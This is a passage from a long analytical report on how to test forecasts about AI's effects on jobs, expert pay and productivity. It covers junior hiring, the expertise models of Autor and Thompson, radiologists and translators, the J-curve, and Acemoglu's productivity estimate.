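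This makes a quiet labour market hard to interpret. If Briggs is right, employment figures from an expansion cannot show how many jobs AI has made vulnerable, and McCrory's forecast of no noticeable rise by July 2027 could come true simply because there is no recession. A recession would not settle the argument either, because researchers would have to separate AI's effect from the recession's. Unemployment would rise, people would blame AI, and exposed young workers would fall behind others, as they did in 2001 and 2008–09.

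### Losses first, new jobs later

The other timing problem could make AI's effect on jobs look worse than it is. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) argues that a new technology reduces jobs at existing firms quickly and creates jobs at new firms slowly. An existing software company has customers and a support desk, so it can save labour as soon as an AI system answers support tickets reliably. A founder who uses AI to write a new product still has to find customers, and may not hire anyone for years.

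One test of the idea used US Census records to study the spread of computers. Between 1982 and 1998, new firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms had a net loss of almost a million a year. By 1998, firms started in 1978 or later employed 42 per cent of workers on private payrolls. Part of the gap arises because a firm in its first year has no jobs to lose, and because some start-ups only take workers from older firms. But each year's new firms still had about 80 per cent of their original employment five years later.

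Esposito and Zhang then compared industries by how exposed they were to automation patents. By 1982, employment at older firms in more exposed industries had fallen behind by about 5 per cent of the industry's 1978 employment for each standard deviation of exposure, and new firms had made up less than one point of that. By 1998 the estimated shortfall at older firms was about 9 points and the gain at new firms about 6, but the margins of error for both include zero. The evidence is therefore strong for the early losses but only suggestive for the later recovery.

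In Esposito and Zhang's model, the effect of AI on paid hours depends heavily on how fast firms adopt it. If AI raised efficiency overnight, firms would cut hours by 4.6 per cent at once. If the same gain spread over seven years, hours would dip by only about a quarter of one per cent and recover after about seven years. US records from the AI era, up to early 2026, show no relation between exposure to language models and either job losses at existing firms or job creation at new ones. Esposito and Zhang point out that their model predicts this result, but that the same result would appear if AI had no effect on employment.

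Recent studies find 10 to 20 per cent more business formation in industries where AI makes starting a firm easier. These studies mostly count applications and registrations, and many registered businesses never hire anyone. A founder with capable AI systems may also need far fewer employees than a founder did in 1985. Official statistics could miss some of the new work because they struggle to capture jobs that emerge from new technologies, as Brookings argues in *Traditional labor market data isn't keeping up with jobs*.

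Optimists could use the delay to explain away any bad figures, and alarmed forecasters could use the wait for a recession to explain away good ones. Both ideas can be tested. If new firms will replace the lost jobs, industries with many recent registrations should have more new firms with employees within a few years, and firms founded since 2023 should grow about as fast as earlier start-ups did. If they stay at two or three people, the computing era is a poor precedent.

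### Data that would separate the explanations

The explanations for the fall in junior employment differ in what they predict about particular firms and dates.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI does beginners' work | Larger falls at firms that use AI more | Not in Denmark up to December 2024 |
| Employers expect AI to do it soon | Similar falls at firms that use AI and firms that don't | Fits Denmark, but other explanations do too |
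| Higher interest rates | The gap narrows after rates peak | The US gap kept widening |
| The pandemic hiring boom ended | Employment falls back to its earlier path and stops | Fits Ogut and Yin; young workers in the ADP records fell further |
| Demand for graduates weakened generally | Graduates in less exposed jobs also fall behind | The ADP gap shrinks when researchers account for education |

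Several of these may be true at once, so a useful study would measure how much each contributes. The most valuable data would be an American version of the Danish records, extended to 2026, showing which firms use AI, for what and since when, linked to each worker's age, occupation, hiring date and pay. The Census Bureau already asks firms whether they use AI, and it holds job records that identify employers and workers' ages. *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Monroe, 2026) describes what federal surveys collect. A yes-or-no question about AI would not be enough, because it would count a firm where one manager writes emails with a chatbot the same as one that has automated its accounts department.

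Meng and Chen ask for a measure of how many hours people in each occupation spend using AI. With it, researchers would not have to assume that use follows exposure scores, and they would know how large an effect to look for. Linked data on each firm's competitors would help with the Danish study's second problem, since researchers could see whether firms without AI lose customers and staff to those with it. To test whether employers are holding back on hiring because of what they expect from AI, researchers would need to ask them why they left a post unfilled and check a year later whether they had filled it.

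Experiments could remove some of the doubt about cause. A large employer could give an AI system to randomly chosen offices first and compare their hiring with that of the offices still waiting. Random assignment would make the two groups similar on average, so the employer would not need to assume parallel trends. But the result would apply to one firm and would not account for customers the firm won from competitors or jobs at firms that did not yet exist.

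Researchers also need to work quickly, because a recession could arrive before the records are ready. Yank-Jacobs reports that the University of Chicago economist Alex Imas wants a "Manhattan Project" to collect economic data in real time. The Stanford group now updates its payroll figures every month, which shortens the delay, but the figures don't show which employers use AI. If researchers record this information before the next downturn, they can compare how many people AI-using firms and other firms dismiss during it and, more importantly, how many they hire back.

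## Measuring the value of human expertise

Counting jobs tests only part of the claim that AI will make human expertise worthless. A forecaster may mean that experts will earn less, that firms will employ fewer of them, that people without their training will be able to do their work, or that machines will become more accurate than experts. Often one of these happens without the others. Chess programs have been far stronger than any human player for about twenty years, yet the best players still make a living from chess. Proofreaders have become fewer and better paid. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a former IBM executive, explains that they used to compare a manuscript with the typeset pages and mark the typesetter's mistakes. Digital typesetting ended that job, and proofreaders now work more like copy editors, on an author's grammar and structure.

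Economists measure the effect of expertise on pay with the expertise premium, the extra pay that scarce knowledge or skill earns over work that most people could do. In *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise*, the MIT researchers Autor and Thompson (2024) compare crossing guards, whose median earnings are $36,370 a year, with air traffic controllers, whose median is $137,380. Both prevent collisions, but controllers earn 3.8 times as much, largely because few people can do their work. If a machine let any adult do it safely, flying would be as safe as before, but most of the $101,010 difference in pay would probably disappear.

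### Which tasks the machine takes

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) models how automation changes this premium. The model ranks workers and tasks on the same scale of expertise, from 0 to 1. A worker can do every task up to her level and none above it. An occupation combines expert tasks, from the bottom of the scale up to some hardest one, with generic tasks such as greeting customers, which anybody can do and which the model assumes machines never take over. A worker must do every task in the occupation that machines don't, so the hardest remaining task determines who can enter.

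Machines take over tasks in order of the expertise required, starting with the least. If they take over some of an occupation's expert tasks but not the hardest, its workers concentrate on the remaining tasks and produce more, and their pay rises as long as the machines are productive enough. Once machines can do the hardest task, only generic work remains. Anyone can do that work, so many more people enter the occupation and pay falls to the level of unskilled work.

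The table gives an example of this in which machines advance from 0.4 to 0.5. In this example, the amount of generic work in an occupation whose hardest task is at level h is 2 × (1 − h), which is one of the settings the model allows.

| | Hardest task at 0.45 | Hardest task at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that machines do, before | 26% | 33% |
| Share of tasks that machines do, after | 29% | 42% |
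| Workers able to do the job, before | 55% | 20% |
| Workers able to do the job, after | 100% | 20% |
| Pay | Falls to the unskilled wage | Rises |

Workers in the second occupation gain, even though an exposure score would rank it as more threatened because machines do more of its work and their share grows faster. Machines take over only another 3 per cent of the first occupation's tasks, but these include the last task that kept other people from entering it.

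Autor and Thompson's claim that automating simple tasks leaves fewer people qualified for an occupation does not hold in the second column, where the qualified share stays at 20 per cent. Under the model's rules, the share cannot fall because removing easy tasks doesn't make the hardest one harder. Employment in that column falls only relative to occupations that have just opened up. For the pool of qualified people to shrink outright, an occupation must also gain harder tasks, as proofreading did.

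### Accounting clerks and inventory clerks

To test the model on real jobs, Autor and Thompson measured expertise by vocabulary, which didn't rely on anyone's opinion of the work. If a task's description contains a rare word that appears almost only in texts about plumbing, the task probably needs a plumber's training. They scored the tasks in US government job descriptions from 1977 and 2018. Because the two databases describe the same task in different words, they matched tasks using software that represents each description as a point, with similar meanings close together. A 1977 task with no close match in 2018 counted as removed, and a 2018 task with no close match in 1977 counted as added. If the writers of one database used more jargon than the writers of the other, that would look like a change in expertise, but it would distort the comparison only if the difference varied between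 occupations.

Autor and Thompson then compared pay and employment in 303 occupations in 1980 and 2018. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), an essay on the same research, they report that occupations requiring one standard deviation more expertise paid 16 to 31 per cent more, even after accounting for education and broad type of occupation. Where the expertise required rose by one standard deviation over the period, pay rose by 18 per cent and employment fell relative to other occupations. Changes in the number of tasks had a separate effect, with employment growing in occupations that gained tasks and shrinking in those that lost them.

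Their favourite example is a pair of office jobs that computers transformed at the same time. Pay is per hour, after inflation.

| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks, number | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
| Accounting clerks, pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks, number | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Inventory clerks, pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

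Accounting software took over filing and arithmetic and left accounting clerks to sort out discrepancies. Scanners and stock systems took over pricing and record-keeping, the part of an inventory clerk's job that needed training, and left counting and shelving. In 1980 inventory clerks earned 9 per cent more than accounting clerks, but by 2018 accounting clerks earned 46 per cent more.

Other explanations fit parts of the table. Online shopping created many warehouse jobs, regardless of the scanners' effect. But higher demand for staff would normally raise their pay, so the fall in pay suggests that the supply of eligible workers also grew, unless weaker unions held pay down. For accounting clerks, Autor and Thompson concede in a footnote that customers may have wanted little more bookkeeping once it became cheap. Their model rules this out by assuming an elasticity above one, the condition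 under which the tax office with the AI system hired more preparers.

Their best evidence avoids some of these problems. They took only the routine tasks that each occupation had in 1977 and calculated how its expertise would change if computers removed all of them. The calculation uses no information about later changes, and it predicted which occupations would lose expertise and pay and which would gain them.

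### Why this is a sharper test

The prediction "AI will hurt accountants" could come true through lower pay, fewer jobs or both, and "AI will help accountants" could come true through higher pay, more jobs or both. If pay rose while the number of jobs fell, both predictions could be counted as correct. Each combination of changes in pay and employment, measured relative to the rest of the economy, points to a different cause.

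| Relative pay | Relative employment | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Down | Machines took the simpler tasks |
| Down | Up | Machines took the expert tasks, and more people qualify |
| Up | Up | Demand for the work grew |
| Down | Down | Demand for people to do the work fell |

A forecaster who uses the model has to say beforehand which of an occupation's tasks are expert and which ones AI will take over first, and then only one row counts as a correct prediction. He could still blame a wrong prediction on demand, which can change at the same time and push the result into another row. But he would have to explain why demand changed, and someone else could check that explanation.

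Autor and Thompson predict that pay will rise for senior software engineers, who lose only routine coding to AI. Junior engineers lose basic programming, the main skill they had to offer, so entry-level pay should fall. Entry-level employment may grow, because people who know what they want to build but can't code well will enter the field. So far, the US payroll records show junior employment falling instead, with base pay almost unchanged. Autor and Thompson also expect doctors' pay to fall if AI can diagnose complex conditions and the law allows nurse practitioners to use it, though they expect medical associations to resist.

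### More experts or less demand for them

After ChatGPT appeared, Frey and Osborne, who produced the 47 per cent estimate in 2013, argued that generative AI mainly lowers the barriers to skilled work. It lets people of average ability produce passable text, images and code, so established professionals face more competition rather than outright replacement. Taxi drivers faced the same kind of competition from ride-hailing apps, because their knowledge of the streets lost its value once every driver had satellite navigation.

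In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, Autor (2024) sees the same mechanism as an opportunity, because workers without elite degrees could take on tasks now reserved for doctors, lawyers and engineers. The two views differ mostly in whose pay they consider, for example that of an experienced lawyer or that of a paralegal newly able to draft contracts.

Some experiments support the first step. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), which tested 13 language models with translators, notes that early experiments in professional and legal work found the largest gains among the least skilled. Similarly, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that an AI tool helped junior customer service agents reach mastery sooner. But these experiments measure people who already have the job, so they don't show whether employers then hire more beginners or decide that they need fewer people altogether.

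A study from Northwestern and MIT predicts weaker demand. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Turning Back the Clock on the Job Market* (2026) describes how Liu, Papanikolaou, Schmidt and Seegmiller compared patents from 1850 to 2024 with a language model's descriptions of the tasks in each census occupation. A task counted as exposed when a patent closely matched it. From 1910 on, more exposed occupations generally grew more slowly. Occupations with only a few exposed tasks did better, because workers could shift their effort to the rest.

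For most of that history, mainly manual work was exposed to technology. When the researchers simulated AI's effect over the next five to ten years, relative demand fell for jobs that are white-collar, better paid or employ more women, and it fell most for jobs that need an average amount of education. Seegmiller calls the predictions broad-brush. They concern shares, so they could hold even if white-collar employment grew, as long as manual employment grew faster.

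If Frey and Osborne are right, pay in the exposed professions should fall while more people do the work, many of them from outside the profession. If falling demand has the stronger effect, pay and the number of workers should both fall relative to manual work. Someone could check this by 2036, when the Northwestern forecast ends, but the researchers would first need to say how large a drop counts.

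### Why average pay misleads

Suppose a consultancy employs 60 senior staff on $100,000 and 40 juniors on $50,000, for an average of $80,000. It buys an AI system and stops hiring juniors, whose number falls to 10. Average pay rises to $92,900 (16 per cent), although nobody got a raise. Economists call this a composition effect. Someone who treats average pay as the price of expertise would wrongly conclude that the firm values its people more.

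This may explain part of the accounting clerks' 39 per cent. If the third of clerks whose jobs disappeared had been the lowest paid, on $8 an hour, the average for the rest would have been about $15.40 instead of $13.07, an increase of 18 per cent without anyone getting a raise. That would partly fit Autor and Thompson's model, which predicts that less skilled workers will leave the occupation. But a school-leaver choosing a career needs to know whether the people in an occupation are earning more or only its average pay has risen. Researchers can find out by following the same people over time, or by comparing the starting pay of new recruits with the same experience in different years.

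Pay also adjusts slowly. Employers seldom cut the wages of people they already employ, so when a skill loses value they first leave vacancies open and later give raises smaller than inflation. *Study provides 'early evidence' that AI could be holding back US wage* (Hale, 2026) reports on research suggesting that AI may be slowing US wage growth rather than taking jobs. Freelancers' rates can fall sooner, because a client can offer less on the next order.

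Licences also protect pay. If only a doctor may sign a report, the doctor can still charge a fee even when a machine could have written the report, so the pay premium reflects the law as well as the doctor's skill.

Quality is the hardest part of expert work to observe, and a machine that seems as good as an expert can turn out not to be. In 1998 US regulators approved software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, after trials in which radiologists did better with it than without. From 2001 Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, paid $7 extra for each screening read with such software, and by 2010 about 74 per cent of mammograms were read that way. *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Mousa) reports a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, in which doctors at the seven clinics that used the software did 20 per cent more biopsies and found no more cancer. Medicare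 ended the extra payment in 2018, after paying more for over a decade without any measurable improvement in the service.

### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. Quiroz-Gutierrez recalls in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that Hinton thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than humans within five years, or by 2026 at the latest. Hinton based his advice about jobs on this prediction about accuracy, but the two have not held up equally well.

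AI overtook radiologists on narrow questions almost immediately. CheXNet, released in 2017, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But most such models look for one condition in one kind of scan, and Mousa reports that their accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points on images from a different hospital.

General-purpose models started much further behind and have been catching up quickly. In September 2025 researchers in India introduced a test of 50 difficult cases. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) gives GPT-5's accuracy as 22 per cent on CT scans, 31 per cent on X-rays and 45 per cent on MRI scans. Qualified radiologists got 83 per cent of the cases right. The researchers later reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Google's model had reached 57 per cent. A harder version with 200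 cases followed in 2026, and it also gives credit when a model answers that it doesn't know. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, radiologists scored 988.7 points out of 2,000 and the best model 758.

Hinton was therefore wrong that AI would outperform radiologists within five years. His ten-year estimate was also wrong for hard cases, though perhaps not by much, since the best model now gets 77 per cent of the radiologists' score on a deliberately difficult test. We can learn little from hard cases about the routine scans that fill most of a working day, on which models may already do better.

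His advice to stop training radiologists has held up less well. The number of active US radiologists has grown by about 10 per cent in ten years, according to the economist Christoph Herpfer, whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed. In May 2026 there were 7,469 open posts, and 1,470 of them had been open for more than 60 days. Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026) reports that training places rose slightly this year to 1,241, of which 97.6 per cent were filled, compared with 98.4 per cent in 2025. If US hospitals had stopped training radiologists in 2017, the country would now be short of roughly five thousand more.

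Radiologists' average income in 2025 was $520,000 by Mousa's figures, 48 per cent more than in 2015. Average hourly pay in the US private sector rose by roughly 45 per cent over the same decade, so radiologists' premium over the average worker barely changed. A later survey, which Quiroz-Gutierrez cites, gives $571,000 for 2025, up 9 per cent in a year, so the premium may have started to widen only recently.

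Radiologists' pay and employment both rose, which points to growing demand. An ageing population needs more scans, and faster reading has led to more scans too. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at one Canadian hospital became 27 per cent more productive on plain X-rays and 98 per cent more productive on CT scans. US imaging per insured patient rose by 60 per cent between 2000 and 2008, and no radiologists lost their jobs because of the switch. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, reading images took up only 36 per cent of radiologists' time. If AI halved that time, imaging would have to grow by about 22 per cent to keep the same number of radiologists busy. Reading images probably takes up a larger share of time for the many radiologists who now work from home and rarely meet a patient.

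Payment and insurance rules have also protected radiologists. Medicare and Medicaid (the programme for people on low incomes) pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading, and some malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone. Nobody knows how much of the radiologists' premium would survive without these rules, so their case is weak evidence about programmers or market analysts, who have no such protection.

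In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and that radiologists would work with AI and become more efficient. That is a fair reading of his claim about accuracy, but his advice to stop training radiologists made sense only if analysing images was nearly the whole job. Some of his critics overreach too. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, sets the prediction beside a shortage of 600 people in the San Francisco area, but these are technologists, who operate the scanners and whose work Hinton wasn't talking about. The same article raises a better worry, that AI may be blocking entry to skilled jobs by taking over the routine work beginners learn from. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, notes that doctors can't safely hand over a task unless they know it well enough to notice when the machine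 is wrong.

### Translators

Translators need no general licence, much of their work is freelance, and they produce text. Machine translation came early, with Google launching its service in 2006, but for years afterwards translators were a standard example of a profession that automation had spared. Michigan Public (2024) still reported that "the great AI massacre of translator jobs has not arrived". Handel's figures, which show growth of 49 per cent in the decade to 2018, seemed to support this.

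Llanos-Paredes and Frey found that Google Translate reduced that growth. They compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google Translate became available as an app, and found that translator employment did worse where more people used it. Places where more people use the app may differ in other ways, so they also used instrumental variables, a statistical method that relies only on differences in use that should have no other connection with translators' jobs, and the result held. Frey estimates that employers would otherwise have created about 28,000 more translator jobs between 2010 and 2023.

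After ChatGPT's release, the fall became visible without any counterfactual. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* (June 2026) reports that translators' share of US employment is almost 20 per cent below its peak, and that their typical pay is now consistently below the national average for the first time. Growth in that series had already become very slow around 2010, which is hard to reconcile with the 49 per cent. The series counts only employees, so some of the difference may be people who went freelance. But freelancers have lost work too. *AI and Jobs* (2023) matched translators on an online platform with similar freelancers in construction design and found that translators took on 9 per cent fewer jobs after ChatGPT's release. Within two years, new translation projects on the main online marketplaces had fallen by almost half.

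Many agencies now have a machine produce the first draft and pay a person to correct it, which is called post-editing. Understanding AI's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI*, an earlier and more hopeful account, found that post-editing was about 40 per cent cheaper than ordinary translation. Customers ordered more, and translators earned less per word but handled more words an hour. Translators benefit only if they work fast enough to make up for the lower rate. The Financial Times reports that one agency cut its rate for subtitles from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it switched to post-editing, so a translator there must handle 3.3 times as much video to earn the same amount. Several translators said that careful checking was more tiring than translating. Many experienced translators refuse the work, and less skilled ones take their place.

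In Autor and Thompson's terms, machine translation took over the expert task of finding the right words in another language and left the simpler task of checking the result. Under their model, pay should fall and less expert people should enter the work, and both have happened. Employment should also rise, but in the United States it has fallen. The model assumes that machines never take over the simple work that remains, but some agencies now skip the human check because they are satisfied with the machine's version. Demand for human translators then falls along with the skill they need.

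Pay can still rise at the top of the market. 虎嗅网's *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026), a Chinese article based on interviews with four translators, reports that written translation once paid 350–500 yuan per thousand characters at the high end and now usually pays 150–200. But the owner of one small firm, who charged 3,500 yuan for a day's interpreting in 2017, now gets up to 8,000 for medical conferences when she deals directly with the client. Clients want people with years of experience, and the low-paid jobs where beginners used to gain it have disappeared or pay almost nothing. Average pay among those still working could therefore hold up even as too few beginners gain the experience to replace them. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) also describes a splitting market, with the low-value end under threat and new technology-related roles for linguists growing.

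Official counts can understate losses among translators, because US statistics put them in the same occupation as interpreters, who work with speech. In *Interpreters Are Suffering Worse Working Conditions as Employers Integrate AI*, the reporter Thompson (2026) found that AI had not replaced the interpreters at one large company, LanguageLine Solutions. If interpreters elsewhere are also keeping their jobs, translators must have lost more than the combined figure suggests. The LanguageLine interpreters did complain of heavier workloads, erratic schedules and burnout, none of which appears in figures for pay or employment.

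In China, the number of people working in translation rose by 0.9 per cent to about 6.87 million, although the industry's output shrank in 2025. These figures come from an industry report, as cited by the head of a translation school in the newspaper article *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗* (樊, 2026). By the same account, machines alone now deliver nearly 30 per cent of the work, and post-editing covers another 40 per cent. More people and lower rates are what Autor and Thompson's model predicts when machines take over the expert tasks. But the output figure leaves out technology companies that sell AI translation, and the headcount doesn't distinguish full-time translators from people who now take only occasional jobs.

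## Testing claims about productivity and growth

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one "can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Firms had been buying computers for about two decades, yet output per hour was growing more slowly than before. Economists call this the Solow paradox. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) reports that US growth in output per hour rose from 1.4 per cent a year in 1984–1995 to 2.2 per cent in 1996–2007, then fell to 1.0 per cent in 2008–2017. Someone who judged computers by these figures would have called them a failure in 1990 and a success in 2005, and in 2015 would have had to explain why productivity growth had slowed while smartphones spread.

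Predictions that AI will transform the economy are also hard to test. If AI lets accountants and translators do more in an hour, the gain should eventually appear in productivity statistics, but economists have to decide how large a gain to expect, how soon, and by which measure.

### Output per hour and total factor productivity

Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked. A firm can raise it just by buying more equipment, so economists also calculate growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that increases in labour and capital do not explain. They multiply the growth rates of hours and capital by the shares of income that go to labour and capital, then subtract the results from the growth rate of output.

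Suppose output grows by 3 per cent, hours by 1 per cent and capital by 4 per cent, and that workers receive 60 per cent of income and owners of capital 40 per cent. Hours account for 0.6 points of growth and capital for 1.6, which leaves 0.8 for total factor productivity (TFP). Labour productivity grows by 2 per cent, but 1.2 points of that come from an increase in capital per hour worked. A boom in data centres can therefore raise output per hour even if nobody works more efficiently.

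Total factor productivity (TFP) is the output growth left after subtracting the contributions of labor and capital, so it also contains every error in the other figures. The economist Moses Abramovitz called it a "measure of our ignorance". Information services cause some of the largest errors, because national accounts mostly record what people pay for. If a woman who would have paid a lawyer $300 for a letter has a free chatbot write it, GDP falls by $300, although she still gets her letter. If a company improves its AI model but charges the same subscription, measured output rises only to the extent that statisticians adjust the price for quality. Statisticians also value software that a firm writes for itself at what it cost to write, so if AI halves that cost, the firm may seem to produce half as much software.

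Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to US consumers beyond what they paid, a little over half a per cent of GDP. But consumers get this kind of benefit from almost everything they buy, and GDP has never included it, so the estimate shows a gap in the national accounts only if AI's benefit is unusually large for its price. The economist Chad Syverson concluded in 2017 that unmeasured quality improvements and free digital services were probably too small to explain the productivity slowdown.

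### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, proposed a different source of error. A firm that adopts a major new technology also has to redesign its processes, train its staff and write new software. The hours spent on this work count as input, but most of what people build does not count as output, so measured productivity falls below its true level. Later, the new processes help produce goods that do count, and measured productivity rises above its true level. Over time, the error dips and then climbs, like the letter J.

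Electricity is the usual precedent for a technology that raises productivity only after a delay. Early electric factories kept the layout of water-powered mills, with machines lined up along one central shaft. They became much more productive only when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor, which took about thirty years.

The J-curve can excuse any result. A believer in AI can call slow productivity growth the dip and fast growth the climb, and then no figure would count against AI. But the theory comes with an equation, which is much less accommodating:

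hidden growth = m × s × (growth of investment − growth of the capital stock)

The share of output that firms spend on the new technology is s, and m is the unrecorded investment that goes with each recorded dollar. Suppose firms spend 1 per cent of output on AI equipment, each recorded dollar comes with three unrecorded ones, investment grows by 30 per cent a year and the stock of equipment grows by 10 per cent. Official figures then understate TFP growth by 3 × 1 × 0.2, or 0.6 percentage points. If firms later spend 2 per cent of output, but investment grows by only 5 per cent and the stock by 15 per cent, official figures overstate TFP growth by 0.6 percentage points.

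The equation therefore rules out a dip unless investment is growing faster than the stock. If AI spending levelled off and productivity stayed low for another decade, the J-curve could not explain the low productivity. The size of the dip is also limited, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate m from the stock market. When investors value a company at more than its recorded assets, the difference suggests how much unrecorded capital it owns. An earlier study of this kind found as much as $11.80 of market value for each dollar of computers. This is the weakest part of the method, since shares can also be expensive because of a monopoly or overexcited investors, and an AI bubble would look just like unrecorded capital.

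Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the idea on AI. US GDP grew by 0.55 points a year less in 2010–2017 than in 2000–2007, which they converted to $107 billion of missing output in 2017. Firms' recorded AI investment was $26–39 billion, so explaining the missing output would have required $2.7 to $4.1 of unrecorded investment for each recorded dollar. They thought this was plausible for 2017 but not for earlier years, when firms spent far less on AI. The calculation is generous to the idea even for 2017, because a steady $107 billion a year of hidden output makes GDP look smaller but doesn't slow its growth. To take 0.55 points off growth every year, hidden investment would have to rise by about another $107 billion every year.

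The evidence is stronger for software and computers. In a later draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that true TFP was 11.3 per cent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent above it at the end of 2017. Official figures therefore understated TFP growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates, and the dip from software was still going on thirty years after Solow's remark.

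In February 2026 Brynjolfsson argued that AI had reached the "harvest phase", in which earlier investment pays off (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). His own equation makes this hard to accept, because a harvest requires investment to grow more slowly than the stock of capital. The five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital in 2025 and were expected to spend about twice that in 2026 (Wachter and Wachter, *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*). Their stock of buildings and equipment cannot be growing as fast. If unrecorded investment follows recorded investment, as the model assumes, AI should still be in the dip that precedes the harvest. Brynjolfsson could still be right if the firms that use AI have slowed their reorganisation while the firms that supply it build faster, but he would need evidence of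 that.

### Acemoglu's 0.07 points a year

The most cited sceptical estimate of AI's effect on productivity is calculated from only four numbers. It comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), first circulated in 2024, which relies on Hulten's theorem. According to the theorem, if a technology makes some tasks cheaper, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by those tasks' share of GDP multiplied by the average cost saving on them.

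To find the share, Acemoglu started from the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues, which imply that tasks worth 19.9 per cent of GDP are exposed to AI. He then assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI on 23 per cent of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6 per cent of GDP. His widely repeated figure of 5 per cent presumably comes from this calculation, so it already allows for cost as well as for what AI can do. To find the saving, he averaged the gains in workers' productivity from two experiments with AI, 14 and 40 per cent, to get 27 per cent. AI saves only labour, not other inputs such as offices and computers, and labour makes up 57 per cent of the cost of these tasks.

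For every $1,000 of GDP, $199 comes from exposed tasks and $46 from tasks worth giving to AI. About $26 of that $46 is pay, and AI saves 27 per cent of it, or $7, so TFP rises by 0.7 per cent over ten years, or 0.07 points a year. The abstract of Acemoglu's first draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), gives 0.71 per cent as an upper limit. He thought the true figure would be lower because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success, while much expert work is hard to learn and has no such measure.

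Aghion and Bunel used the same formula and got almost ten times as much.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Acemoglu's annual result if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks, share of GDP | 0.199 | 0.60 | 0.21 points |
| Share of those worth giving to AI | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.15 points |
| Saving on labour | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.10 points |
| Labour's share of the cost | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.07 points |
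| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | |
| TFP gain a year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | |

About half of the disagreement (on a logarithmic scale) comes from exposure. Aghion and Bunel took 60 per cent from a study that defined exposure loosely, by which human abilities AI overlaps with, not which tasks it speeds up. The study also counted tasks rather than GDP. Aghion and Bunel's second input, the share of exposed tasks worth automating, is easier to defend. Acemoglu's 23 per cent comes from research on computer vision, which estimated how many visual tasks were worth automating at the prices of the time. If computing costs keep falling by 22 per cent a year, the same research puts the share at about 50 per cent after ten years. For the saving on labour, Aghion and Bunel added an experiment in which programmers gained 56 per cent, which Acemoglu had left out because the task was too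 narrow. They also used the call-centre workers' gain after several months, about 25 per cent, instead of the 14 per cent of their first month.

Aghion and Bunel get 1.24 points a year with the highest value of every input and 0.07 with the lowest. They also made a separate estimate of 0.8 to 1.3 points by assuming that AI will raise productivity growth as much as earlier technologies did. European productivity growth rose by 1.3 points with electricity in the 1920s, and American growth by 0.8 points with computers after 1995. These are gains in output per hour, which include the effect of extra equipment, so they are not comparable with Acemoglu's TFP figure. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) blur the two methods in their survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, where they give Aghion and Bunel's range as 0.5 to 1.3 points of TFP, which matches neither estimate.

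Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applied Acemoglu's framework with newer studies and more occupations. Karger and colleagues report that it projects GDP to be 1.5 per cent higher by 2035, or roughly 0.15 percentage points a year. This is twice Acemoglu's figure but still small.

All these versions leave out the possibility that AI speeds up research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this the paper's biggest problem and argues that even a modest shift towards computing-heavy research could double productivity growth. Aghion and Bunel accept that their own estimate omits it. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) explains that the light bulb raised productivity growth only while people were installing it, whereas a technology that helps people invent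 things can keep growth higher for much longer. Acemoglu's formula assumes that AI raises growth only temporarily, which is reasonable for drafting letters but not for designing drugs or chips.

### What ten years of data could show

Acemoglu's forecast specifies a number and a time horizon, which makes it good compared with most predictions about AI. Whether anyone could tell that it was wrong depends on how much TFP growth varies for other reasons. Since the late 1980s, annual US TFP growth has had a standard deviation of about one percentage point. Good and bad years partly cancel out over a decade, so if each year were independent, the ten-year average would have a standard error of 1/√10, or about 0.32 percentage points.

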